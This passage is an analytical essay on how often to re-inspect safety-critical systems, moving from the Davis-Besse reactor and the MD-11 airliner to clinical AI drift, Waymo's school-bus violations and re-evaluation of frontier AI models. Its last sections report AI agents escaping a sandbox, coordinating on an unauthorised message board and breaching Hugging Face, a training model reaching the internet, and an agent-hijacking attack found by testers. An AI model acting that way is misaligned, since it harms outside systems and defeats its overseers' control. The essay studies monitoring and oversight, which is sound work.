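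In August 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency then agreed to let it run until 16 February.

The negotiation was about cracked nozzles. Reactor coolant contains boric acid, which leaves a white deposit where the coolant leaks, so inspectors look for deposits around the base of each nozzle. At Davis-Besse, old deposits covered part of the reactor vessel head and hid some of the nozzles. Staff attributed these deposits to leaking joints higher up. Inspectors could see the head only through small openings, and the company had repeatedly postponed cutting larger ones.

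During the previous refuelling, in 2000, some of the deposits had been red-brown. Boric acid doesn't contain iron, so the colour meant that steel was rusting somewhere. Staff removed part of the deposit and restarted the plant. Rust particles were also clogging filters on the radiation monitors, so technicians changed the filters more often.

In March 2002 workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a cavity in the head beside it. Boric acid from the crack had corroded the steel down to the stainless steel lining, leaving only the lining to hold back the reactor's pressure, which it was not designed to do. The NRC initially reported that the lining was about three-eighths of an inch (10 millimetres) thick.

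Engineers had known for years that boric acid could corrode steel, but many believed that it would dry out on the hot head and do little harm there. Neither side had considered a cavity when arguing about whether to run until February. The risk calculation could have been correct about cracked nozzles, but it did not cover the corrosion. The earlier shutdown happened to reduce the exposure to that danger by about six weeks.

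The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had in effect required proof of a safety problem before it would order a shutdown, instead of requiring the company to provide reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The NRC's chairman disputed the criticism. The inspector general's view seems right for any case that depends on inspection. If deposits cover a nozzle, the operator has no inspection result for it, and that should count against continued operation.

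### Signs that a regime is failing

A judge can look for similar trouble before an accident, even without knowing the failure mechanism.

One warning sign is a limit that is raised to fit the findings. NASA accepted more erosion as it observed more. As with EDF's graphite cores, whoever is judging the case has to ask what new evidence supported each increase. If that evidence always appears just after the damage has reached the old limit and always favours the operator, someone independent should redo the analysis.

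The MD-11 case shows how reports can fail to reach the person who needs them. Tracing a few findings from mechanics' notes to the engineer responsible for the failure analysis is a better way to detect this than counting the reports an organisation files, which will not reveal it. The trace should establish whether the engineer heard about each finding and whether the description still included the damage to neighbouring parts.

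Another sign is that mechanics repair the damage but nobody explains it. Maintenance records often show the same job being done more and more frequently. At Davis-Besse, for example, mechanics changed a monitor's filters increasingly often, and each change fixed the monitor. A judge should ask what share of closed findings has a recorded cause, and be suspicious of any cause entered only because the form required one.

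Finally, a calculation may lengthen intervals even though evidence from service suggests they should be shorter. A reviewer can check for this in about a minute by comparing the proposed threshold with the age of the youngest part found with the damage. For the MD-11's lugs, the threshold was 29,260 and the youngest damaged part's age was 6,058.

### A procedure for handling a finding

The procedure, like a stop condition, should be in writing before the first inspection. The times below suit the water company and would need to change for other systems.

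1. **Preserve the evidence.** The inspector measures and photographs the damage before anyone cleans or repairs it, keeps any broken part, and records which areas nobody could see.
2. **Tell the right people the same day.** The inspector tells the engineer in charge and the analyst who wrote the failure analysis. Both receive the inspector's own description, including any damage to neighbouring parts.
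3. **Compare the finding with the written forecast.** If its kind, place, size and timing are all within the forecast, the engineer arranges any repair, records the result and continues. If any of them is not, the case is open again.
4. **Decide whether to stop.** The machine stops at once if the finding meets a stop condition, if it affects a part whose failure could kill someone, if it affects the backup for such a part, or if inspectors could not complete the inspection. Anyone in the chain may stop the machine. Only the independent reviewer may restart it.
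5. **Look at the other units.** The engineer lists every unit with the same part or the same use and has the most exposed ones inspected first. If a second unit has the damage, or if it could plausibly be present in all of them and the failure could kill, all of them stop until inspected.
6. **Tell outsiders within three days.** The manufacturer, the regulator and other known operators all receive the same account, with photographs and the part's age, even if the cause is unknown.
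7. **Test an explanation.** The analyst proposes a mechanism and predicts something else that inspectors should see if it is right. They then go and look.
8. **Remake the case.** The reviewer decides again on the damage limit, the inspection method, the interval and the expiry date. The file includes any dissent, and it stays open until the finding has an explanation or the case no longer depends on having one.

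In the pump example, the company stops the pump at step 4 because of the second crack. The analyst might then propose that corrosion is starting the cracks, and predict small pits near both of them. If inspectors find no pits, the company still can't explain the cracks, but it has avoided running the pump on the basis of a wrong explanation.

The 2007 finding on the MD-11 would also have reached step 4, because a cracked lug is damage to a part whose failure could destroy the airplane. At step 7, predicting damaged lugs on other airplanes with split races would have led someone back to the 2002 report.

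### Would this ground every fleet?

Operators will object that machines produce surprises too often to ground a fleet for each one. An FAA manager quoted by Aviation Week said that Boeing alone sends the agency about 4,000 safety reports a year, which is about eleven a day. About half concern potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 lead to an airworthiness directive, an order that operators must obey.

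Stopping also causes problems. A water company without its pump may have to ration water, and an airline that removes engines to inspect bearings gives its mechanics new chances to make mistakes. The worst effect would probably be on reporting, because mechanics who know that recording an odd mark will cancel the week's flights will sometimes not record it.

Reopening a safety case usually doesn't require stopping the machine, because most reopened cases need only an engineer's time. The machine should stop if the finding contradicts something the safety argument relies on and the failure could kill someone before the engineers have an answer. If the finding contradicts the argument but the failure couldn't kill anyone that soon, the machine can run under tighter limits until a fixed date. For the MD-11 in 2007, the most valuable step would have been to calculate the load on both lugs with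 a split race between them, which required no grounding. If that calculation had shown that both lugs could fail, a one-time inspection of the fleet would have followed, and then perhaps a grounding.

Someone still has to decide which findings contradict the argument. Boeing's review board examined the right incident in 2007 but reached the wrong conclusion, and everyone who relied on its decision then treated the matter as settled. One remedy is for independent engineers to re-examine a random sample of findings that the manufacturer has classed as harmless. A 5% sample would be about 100 of Boeing's reports a year. It would have only a 5% chance of including any one misjudged report, and about a 30% chance of including at least one of seven related ones. The same effort would be better used to re-examine every supposedly harmless finding that mentions damage to a part whose failure could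 destroy the airplane. The cracked lug of 2007 would have qualified if the report had mentioned it.

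## Re-inspecting AI systems that do one job, in hospitals and vehicles

Software doesn't crack or corrode, so a model that reads mammograms will normally give an image the same score in its third year as on its first day, unless somebody changes the program. But the patients get older, the hospital buys new scanners, radiologists change their habits and the supplier issues new versions. Engineers use "drift" to mean a change in an AI system's inputs, surroundings or performance since it was approved.

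Drift can gradually make a sound model worse, and is sometimes visible early enough to serve as a precursor. A fault present from the start often has no precursor, as with the pump program's fault, which causes a failure only when two sensors fail together.

AI systems that do one job are easier to re-inspect than general-purpose models because someone can eventually determine whether each answer was right, though in a hospital this may take three years.

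### Drift as a warning

Google's mammography model scores each set of images and recommends recalling the woman for more tests if the score is above a threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of the model. The first used past mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. The second used 9,266 new cases at 12 sites in London during the winter of 2023–24. Radiologists did not see the model's results in the second test, so it could not affect anyone's care.

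The researchers had set the threshold with images from about 2016. On the new cases, the model flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. New equipment was probably part of the reason. In the older data, the model flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. The human readers had changed too, and now recalled fewer healthy women.

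After about two weeks, the researchers adjusted the threshold, and the model's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its ability to rank cancers above healthy breasts was as good as before, so it had not become worse at reading mammograms. The recall rate was a useful warning because it was available at once, whereas the number of missed cancers would not be known for years.

Some drift may not trigger an alarm. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a simulated classifier's precision, the share of its positive results that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but monitors that compared new inputs with old ones raised no reliable alarm. This is one simulation, in a paper that recommends its own method of testing models before release, but it is enough to show that the absence of an alarm doesn't prove a model is still accurate.

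Many changes in a system's inputs do no harm. Nowlan and Heap allowed inspection to replace an age limit only if the warning period was reasonably consistent, and nobody has shown that the time between input drift and harm is consistent enough. A hospital can therefore treat drift as a reason to investigate, but it can't use drift to calculate how long it may wait.

### How many patients a check needs

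Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag chest X-rays that may show lung cancer. When the hospital approved the model, its sensitivity was 90%, meaning it flagged the X-rays of 90% of people who had the cancer. The hospital wants to know if sensitivity has fallen to 80%. It can measure this only on patients with confirmed lung cancer, and it gets five of them a week.

The statistician allows a 5% chance of a false alarm if sensitivity is still 90%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The number of confirmed cancers needed is

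*n* = [(1.645√(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842√(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate. At five a week, 69 cases take about 14 weeks. The answer depends heavily on the size of the fall:

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cancers needed | Time at five a week |
|---|---:|---:|
| 85% | About 250 | 50 weeks |
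| 80% | 69 | 14 weeks |
| 70% | About 20 | 4 weeks |

A four-week check has only 20 cancer cases, which is enough to detect a collapse in sensitivity but too few to detect smaller changes reliably. If sensitivity were still 90%, the measured figure would be 80% or lower in about one check in eight. If sensitivity had fallen to 80%, the measured figure would still be 90% or higher in one check in five. The hospital could set an alarm at five missed cancers per check, but each check would have only a 37% chance of detecting the fall to 80%, and there would be at least one false alarm in 44% of years in which sensitivity stayed at 90%.

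A running score makes better use of the same patients. The hospital adds 6 points for each missed cancer, subtracts 1 for each flagged one, never lets the score go below zero, and investigates when it reaches 30. While sensitivity stays at 90%, a false alarm occurs about once every three and a half years. If sensitivity falls to 80%, a score starting from zero takes about 12 weeks on average to reach 30. Even if the hospital updates the score every day, detecting that fall still takes about 60 patients with cancer on average. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum chart, and *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes earlier work that applied such charts to clinical AI.

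This check also differs from measuring a crack, because it counts failures that have already happened. Of the 70 patients with cancer in those 14 weeks, the model misses about 14 instead of seven. A hospital that cannot accept seven extra missed cancers needs another safeguard, such as a radiologist who reads every X-ray the model marks as clear.

### Late and missing diagnoses

The 14-week estimate holds only if the hospital learns at once who has cancer. In British breast screening, a woman whose cancer everyone misses may not be diagnosed until symptoms appear or until her next appointment three years later. Kelly and colleagues therefore followed the women in their older data for 39 months. If 69 cases take 14 weeks to arrive and 39 months to confirm, a fall in sensitivity that starts today will show up in about three and a half years.

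The model's sensitivity was 91% when only cancers found at screening were counted, but 54% when Kelly and colleagues also counted cancers that appeared later. A hospital that reported only the 91% would have left out most of the cancers that the model missed. The first human reader's sensitivity was 44% with the later cancers included, so the model's 54% was not a bad result.

Missing diagnoses can also hide a decline in sensitivity. Suppose 100 of the hospital's patients have lung cancer. Doctors investigate everyone the model flags, but only a quarter of the patients it misses ever return to the same hospital for a diagnosis. If the true sensitivity is 90%, the hospital records 90 flagged cancers and an average of 2.5 missed ones, giving an apparent sensitivity of 97%. If the true sensitivity falls to 80%, it records 80 flagged cancers and an average of five missed ones, giving 94%. The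 ten-point fall therefore appears as a fall of about three points, which takes about 214 recorded cancers to detect. The hospital could avoid this problem by fully investigating a random sample of the patients the model doesn't flag, but few of them would have cancer, and the tests carry risks of their own.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends two formal tests, one for a change in the patients and one for a change in the model's performance. It acknowledges that the second test needs confirmed outcomes, which are often late, expensive or missing.

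One way to shorten the wait is to monitor an earlier outcome. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests that a hospital with a model for 30-day survival could monitor how well it predicts 5-day survival. In breast screening, changes in the recall rate can be detected even sooner. Detecting a rise from 6.3% to 10.9%, the difference between the two mammography machines, takes about 207 mammograms under the same statistical requirements, whereas collecting 69 screen-detected cancers takes nearly 9,000, because fewer than 1% of the London women had one. However, the recall rate would not reveal that a model had started missing more cancers if it still recalled just as many women.

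### When treatment changes the score

Doctors act on a model's predictions, and their actions affect the outcomes that the hospital later uses to judge the model. Ansari, Baur and Admon call these actions "confounding medical interventions" in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026).

Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without treatment, and a model flags 90 of them. Doctors treat the 90 and prevent half from deteriorating. The records show that 55 patients deteriorated, of whom the model had flagged 45. Its sensitivity appears to be 82%, so a check designed to detect a fall from 90% to 80% could report a decline because the treatment worked. The 45 patients who avoided deterioration through treatment also look like false alarms.

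The distortion can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Hospitals often identify sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from records of who received antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to be counted as having sepsis, which makes the alert look correct.

A silent trial like the one in London avoids both problems, but only before doctors start using the model. After that, a hospital could withhold the alerts for a random sample of patients, which would be hard to defend if the alerts help. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes statistical methods that estimate what would have happened under a given treatment. These methods need accurate records of why doctors treated some patients and not others, which hospitals may not have.

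### What monitoring has found

The Epic Sepsis Model shows why each hospital needs its own evidence. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes a 2021 study at a large academic hospital in which the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of scoring a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside studies.

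Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, starting when each system switched it on. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

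The new version still behaved very differently from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital system had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at those thresholds had sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

The headline figures also leave out some patients. The model is unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who already had sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If they are counted as misses, the model caught about 42% of cases there, not 60%. This is the same problem as having a part of the pump shaft that the ultrasonic beam doesn't reach.

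Sepsis is common and quick to confirm. Michigan had nearly 80 cases a week that counted towards the study, so it could collect 69 in less than a week. The right interval for re-checking a model therefore depends on the disease as well as the model. Checking every hospital model quarterly would not be often enough for sepsis and would be far too often for breast cancer.

Other models have changed less. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 model whose AUROC stayed at about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a modest decline for a model that predicts deaths after surgery, though the patients in live use differed from those in the original study. This evidence covers only a few models over short periods, but performance seems to differ more between hospitals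 than it does over a few months in one hospital. A model probably needs more checking when it is installed somewhere new than when it stays where it is.

### Who switches the model off

The London researchers wrote down that the model's recall rate should not exceed the first reader's by more than two percentage points, and that the number of cases sent to a panel of experts should stay below 2.5 times the usual number. After the threshold was adjusted, the model met the recall limit at one service, but at the other its recall rate exceeded the first reader's by more than five points. This harmed nobody because the study was silent. In ordinary use, the service would have needed to decide beforehand whether to adjust the threshold again or switch the model off.

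*Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends "stop rules" with a named owner. The hospital could stop using the chest X-ray model when the running score reaches 30, when the share of X-rays it flags moves outside a set range, or when a new scanner or software version arrives. A named radiologist would have authority to stop it, and someone who did not choose the model would decide when to restart it.

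Switching the model off also requires enough people to take over its work. Kelly and colleagues estimated that replacing the second human reader with the model would cut total reading time by 32%. A screening service that reduced its staff to match would need about 47% more reading time as soon as it switched the model off. Like the water company with only one pump, it would then have a strong reason to discount the warning.

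Many hospitals lack the monitoring that would warn them of a problem. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their models after installing them in 2024, and that most of those did not continuously check for drift.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began to slow or stop for these buses and then drive past them.

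Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. It had been harmless until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on.

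Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). That record is weak evidence about this fault, because most of the miles came before the new release and most didn't include a stopped school bus. Waymo knows of 12 police citations for the fault between 25 September and 14 November, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles at about two million miles a week. If the fault appeared no more often than the citations, a million miles of ordinary test driving would have had about a two-in-five chance of missing it. A few hundred staged encounters with school buses might have been much more revealing, but only if someone had thought to repeat them after a change to the prediction software.

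Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after most cars received the release. Engineers identified the cause in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report. Waymo detected the fault fairly quickly for one without a precursor, but detection still depended on cars passing school buses.

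The Austin school district documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating around schools when children were arriving and leaving. On 24 November, a regulator asked Waymo in an email, which NHTSA published, whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined to suspend the service, and the district reported five more incidents after the software updates, according to Axios (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

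I think Waymo should have accepted the restriction, although it could argue that nobody had been hurt, that the cars' sensors could still detect children, and that human drivers often pass school buses too. The restriction would have affected a few hours a day, and the failure could have killed a child before the engineers knew whether their fix worked. Waymo did accept a restriction of this kind in 2026, when its cars were at risk of driving into closed construction zones on freeways and, according to NHTSA, it restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy.

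The update did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), also records that five human drivers passed the same bus. The November update addressed the car's own reasoning about blocking a bus, so it would not help if a person gave the car a wrong answer.

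In November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that most of the incidents came after the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police don't issue a citation every time a car passes a stopped school bus.

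### What the rules require

Regulators generally tell companies to monitor AI systems without saying how often or what result should end their use. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* criticizes both US and European authorities for stressing monitoring without specifying a method for detecting a decline in performance.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many diagnostic models as medical devices. Its guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, lets a manufacturer obtain approval for certain future changes in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes, the tests that each must pass, and the risks. An update that fails its tests cannot be released under the plan, but the plan does not require anyone to stop using the existing version if its accuracy falls. In September 2025 the FDA asked for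 public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect drift, but the request did not create any new duty.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life, under a written plan. Hospitals and other users must suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for that risk. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

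The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which already applies to medical devices that use AI, comes closest to setting an inspection interval. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices must update a safety report at least once a year, and those of medium-risk devices at least every two years. But a manufacturer could submit the report on time and still have too few confirmed cases to detect a fall in the device's sensitivity.

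For driverless vehicles, a standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, with short deadlines for serious ones. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company filed its report on 28 January. NHTSA also opened an investigation. Because the order covers only crashes, it did not require Waymo to report the incidents in Austin, in which its cars passed school buses without hitting anything, even though those incidents were the nearest thing to a warning.

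| Rule | Inspection interval | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on change plans | None | Blocks an update that fails its tests, but not the version in use |
| FDA request for comments on performance in use | None | None |
| EU AI Act | None, although monitoring must continue throughout the system's life | General duty to suspend a risky system, with no figure |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Safety report every one or two years | General duty to correct or withdraw an unsafe device, with no figure |
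| NHTSA crash-reporting order | None, only deadlines after a crash | None |
| US vehicle recall law | None | A safety defect requires a remedy, but the vehicles may keep running meanwhile |

A hospital or vehicle operator can therefore comply with all of these rules without choosing an inspection interval or stop condition that would detect the failure it is worried about, so it has to set both itself.

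### Periodic checks or continuous monitoring?

People who favour continuous monitoring point out that software can change overnight. If a hospital installs a new scanner the day after a quarterly check, the model could perform badly for three months before anyone looks, whereas a monitor might detect the change in recall rate within days. A single software release changed how Waymo's cars behaved, and monitoring in the field found the first known case. Once the monitoring software is in place, running it for another day costs very little.

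Periodic checks can test whether a model was right, which is harder than recording the data a monitor usually collects automatically, such as the inputs, the model's scores and the recall rate. The test may require experts to review images, trace patients who went elsewhere and account for the effects of treatment. Hospitals can't do this every day, and daily results would rest on too few patients anyway. An outside reviewer can also examine a periodic check more easily than thousands of automatic alerts, most of which may be false.

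A periodic check has to use new cases. Running a fixed model on the same stored X-rays every quarter produces the same score each time, even if the hospital's patients and scanners have changed. Stored cases are useful for detecting a change in the software, so the hospital should run them whenever the supplier issues a new version.

The hospital should probably monitor daily the chest X-ray model's inputs and the share of X-rays it flags, and audit its accuracy after every 69 or so confirmed cancers, whether that takes 14 weeks or a year. It should also check the model after any change of scanner or software version, before relying on it again. A driverless car should likewise be checked after each new software release, including in rare situations such as stopped school buses, even if the engineers did not mean to change how the car handles them.

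## Re-evaluating general-purpose AI models

The hospital could check its chest X-ray model because somebody eventually learned which patients had cancer. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes programs, answers letters and summarises contracts, so there is no single job to check. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps by themselves, using tools such as a web browser. Nobody can list everything such a model might do wrong. The failures that worry developers most include an agent breaking into computers it was never told to touch and a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

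Developers can't predict such failures from a known mechanism, so they rely on tests before release and on re-evaluation, which means repeating tests on a model already in use.

### The intervals developers have set

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The report covers every publicly released model and some that only Anthropic's staff use. It describes what the models can do, how they behave in tests, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic must also explain in the report why the benefits justify that risk. An extra analysis is required between reports if Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, or if it finds that an internal model poses significantly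 greater risks. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish.

Earlier versions of the policy tied testing to the growth of the models. From October 2024, Anthropic had to make a full assessment whenever "effective compute", the computing power used in training adjusted for better algorithms, had grown fourfold. It also had to make one after six months of improvements added after training, up from three. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished the last round under the three-month limit three days late, and says it chose six months to avoid rushed work.

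Three days is trivial, and two thorough rounds of tests a year may well be better than four hasty ones. But both intervals were set by the testers' workload, which has nothing to do with how fast a model can become dangerous. The pump engineer's three-month interval had the same weakness.

The fourfold trigger was better in this respect. In an example in the policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If the pace of progress doubled, which the policy equates with 81-fold growth a year, it would take less than four months. The trigger would therefore have brought tests forward as development sped up, much as a burn-up limit does for a reactor that runs harder. A fixed schedule doesn't adjust to the pace of development, so the current policy relies on Anthropic to recognise when a new model is "significantly more capable".

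OpenAI re-evaluates its models when it prepares a release. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the 2025 version, promised that OpenAI would publish its findings with each major release. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leaders, who decide. A critic's post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the framework did not yet specify what OpenAI would do about a Critical model, or how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

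The law has begun to affect these voluntary schemes. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which helps companies comply with the AI Act. The framework has sections on responding to critical incidents, reporting on models and assessing the framework itself.

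### What happens when a model crosses a limit

Anthropic originally promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for what its models could do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the February 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced that promise with a commitment to delay development or release in only two situations. Both involve a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Anthropic adds that it may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing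 so.

Anthropic's reason is that a pause by one developer might make the world less safe, because the others would carry on and those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by a leader of the rewrite, says that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. OpenAI has a similar escape clause, saying that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

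Anthropic may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but that argument is equally strong whether the model is safe or dangerous. An airline that found a cracked lug could not defend its next flight by pointing out that a rival was flying with worse cracks. A judge should ask for separate claims that the model is safe enough and that stopping it would not help. The new policy makes this easier by requiring a Risk Report to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

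The new commitment is a weak stop condition, however. Whether Anthropic has to stop depends partly on what its competitors are doing, which no test of Claude can establish. The policy also sets no test result at which Anthropic must withdraw a model already in use. Normally the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is good enough. If it relies heavily on comparison with competitors, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

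The limit is also hard to measure, whereas EDF could count cracked bricks. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its latest model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic has since revised the threshold's definition twice.

### A model that does not age

Testing an AI model has some advantages over inspecting metal parts. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which stay fixed until the company installs a new version. Every copy is identical, so a test of one applies to them all, whereas no single Comet cabin could represent its fleet. A company can run thousands of copies overnight, and testing doesn't use up the model. A tester can also give last year's version and this year's the same tasks and compare the results directly.

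However, the case for testing at calendar intervals is weaker when a model's weights are fixed. As with the hospital's stored X-rays, repeating the same tests is of little use unless something has changed. The company may have connected the model to new tools, users may have found new uses for it, or testers may have become better at drawing out its capabilities. A company should therefore test after each such change and use scheduled tests mainly to catch changes it missed.

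A model's connection to tools can matter as much as the model itself. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session. A test of the model alone would have missed this, and so would an ordinary security test of the software around it.

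### One task in ten thousand

Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in one task out of every 10,000, and that tasks are independent of one another. The chance that a test of 1,000 tasks will show it at least once is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5%

If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, it will do the same thing about 100 times daily. If a quarterly test misses this behavior, it will happen about 9,000 times before the next test.

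If a test of 1,000 tasks finds no failures, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate. At a million tasks a day, that could still mean 3,000 failures a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-10,000 behaviour at least once, the company needs about 30,000 test tasks. That many is affordable when the tasks are short, but much less so when each takes an agent several hours and an expert has to read the result.

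Common misbehaviour is much easier to find than rare misbehaviour. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, a test of 40 runs would have about a 97% chance of including at least one. Passing such a test is therefore good evidence that a model does not misbehave often, but poor evidence that it is safe to act for millions of people, since even rare misbehaviour could affect many of them.

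It is optimistic to assume that agents misbehave independently of one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, after exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board. If misbehaviour came in outbreaks of 700, an average rate of one in 10,000 would mean one outbreak in every seven million tasks. A 1,000-task test would almost certainly miss such an outbreak, but a model handling a million tasks a day in service would have one about once a week.

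Sampling real work can reveal failures that a test can't. Suppose the company's agent does a million tasks a day and 100 of them are bad. If the company reviewed a random 1%, the sample would include one bad task a day on average, and about a 95% chance of at least one within three days. By then the agent would have done about 300 bad tasks. That may be acceptable if it is sending rude letters, but not if it is breaking into hospitals' computer systems. Customers would also have to accept that someone reads some of their work.

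### A warning period of hours

A fatigue crack grows for months before the part breaks, but a model may misbehave because of an unusual request or a badly sealed test environment, with no earlier change in its behaviour that a tester could have measured. The pump program had the same problem, and a model has far more possible inputs. Testers also can't predict when a model will misbehave from gradual changes in what people ask of it.

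The July breach gave some warning after it started. The agents first escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to work in. OpenAI later replayed the record of the attack through an improved monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert at a point in the record about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

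The escape was therefore a precursor with a warning period of about 31 hours. A daily review of the logs would have caught it at least seven hours before the failure. A weekly review at a random time would have had an 18% chance of falling within the warning period. For a quarterly review the chance would have been 1.4%, so tests every three to six months can't be relied on to protect against a failure like this.

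The replay is weaker evidence than a blind trial would be, because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it built the system. The system had a fairer test in September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

### How continuous monitoring works

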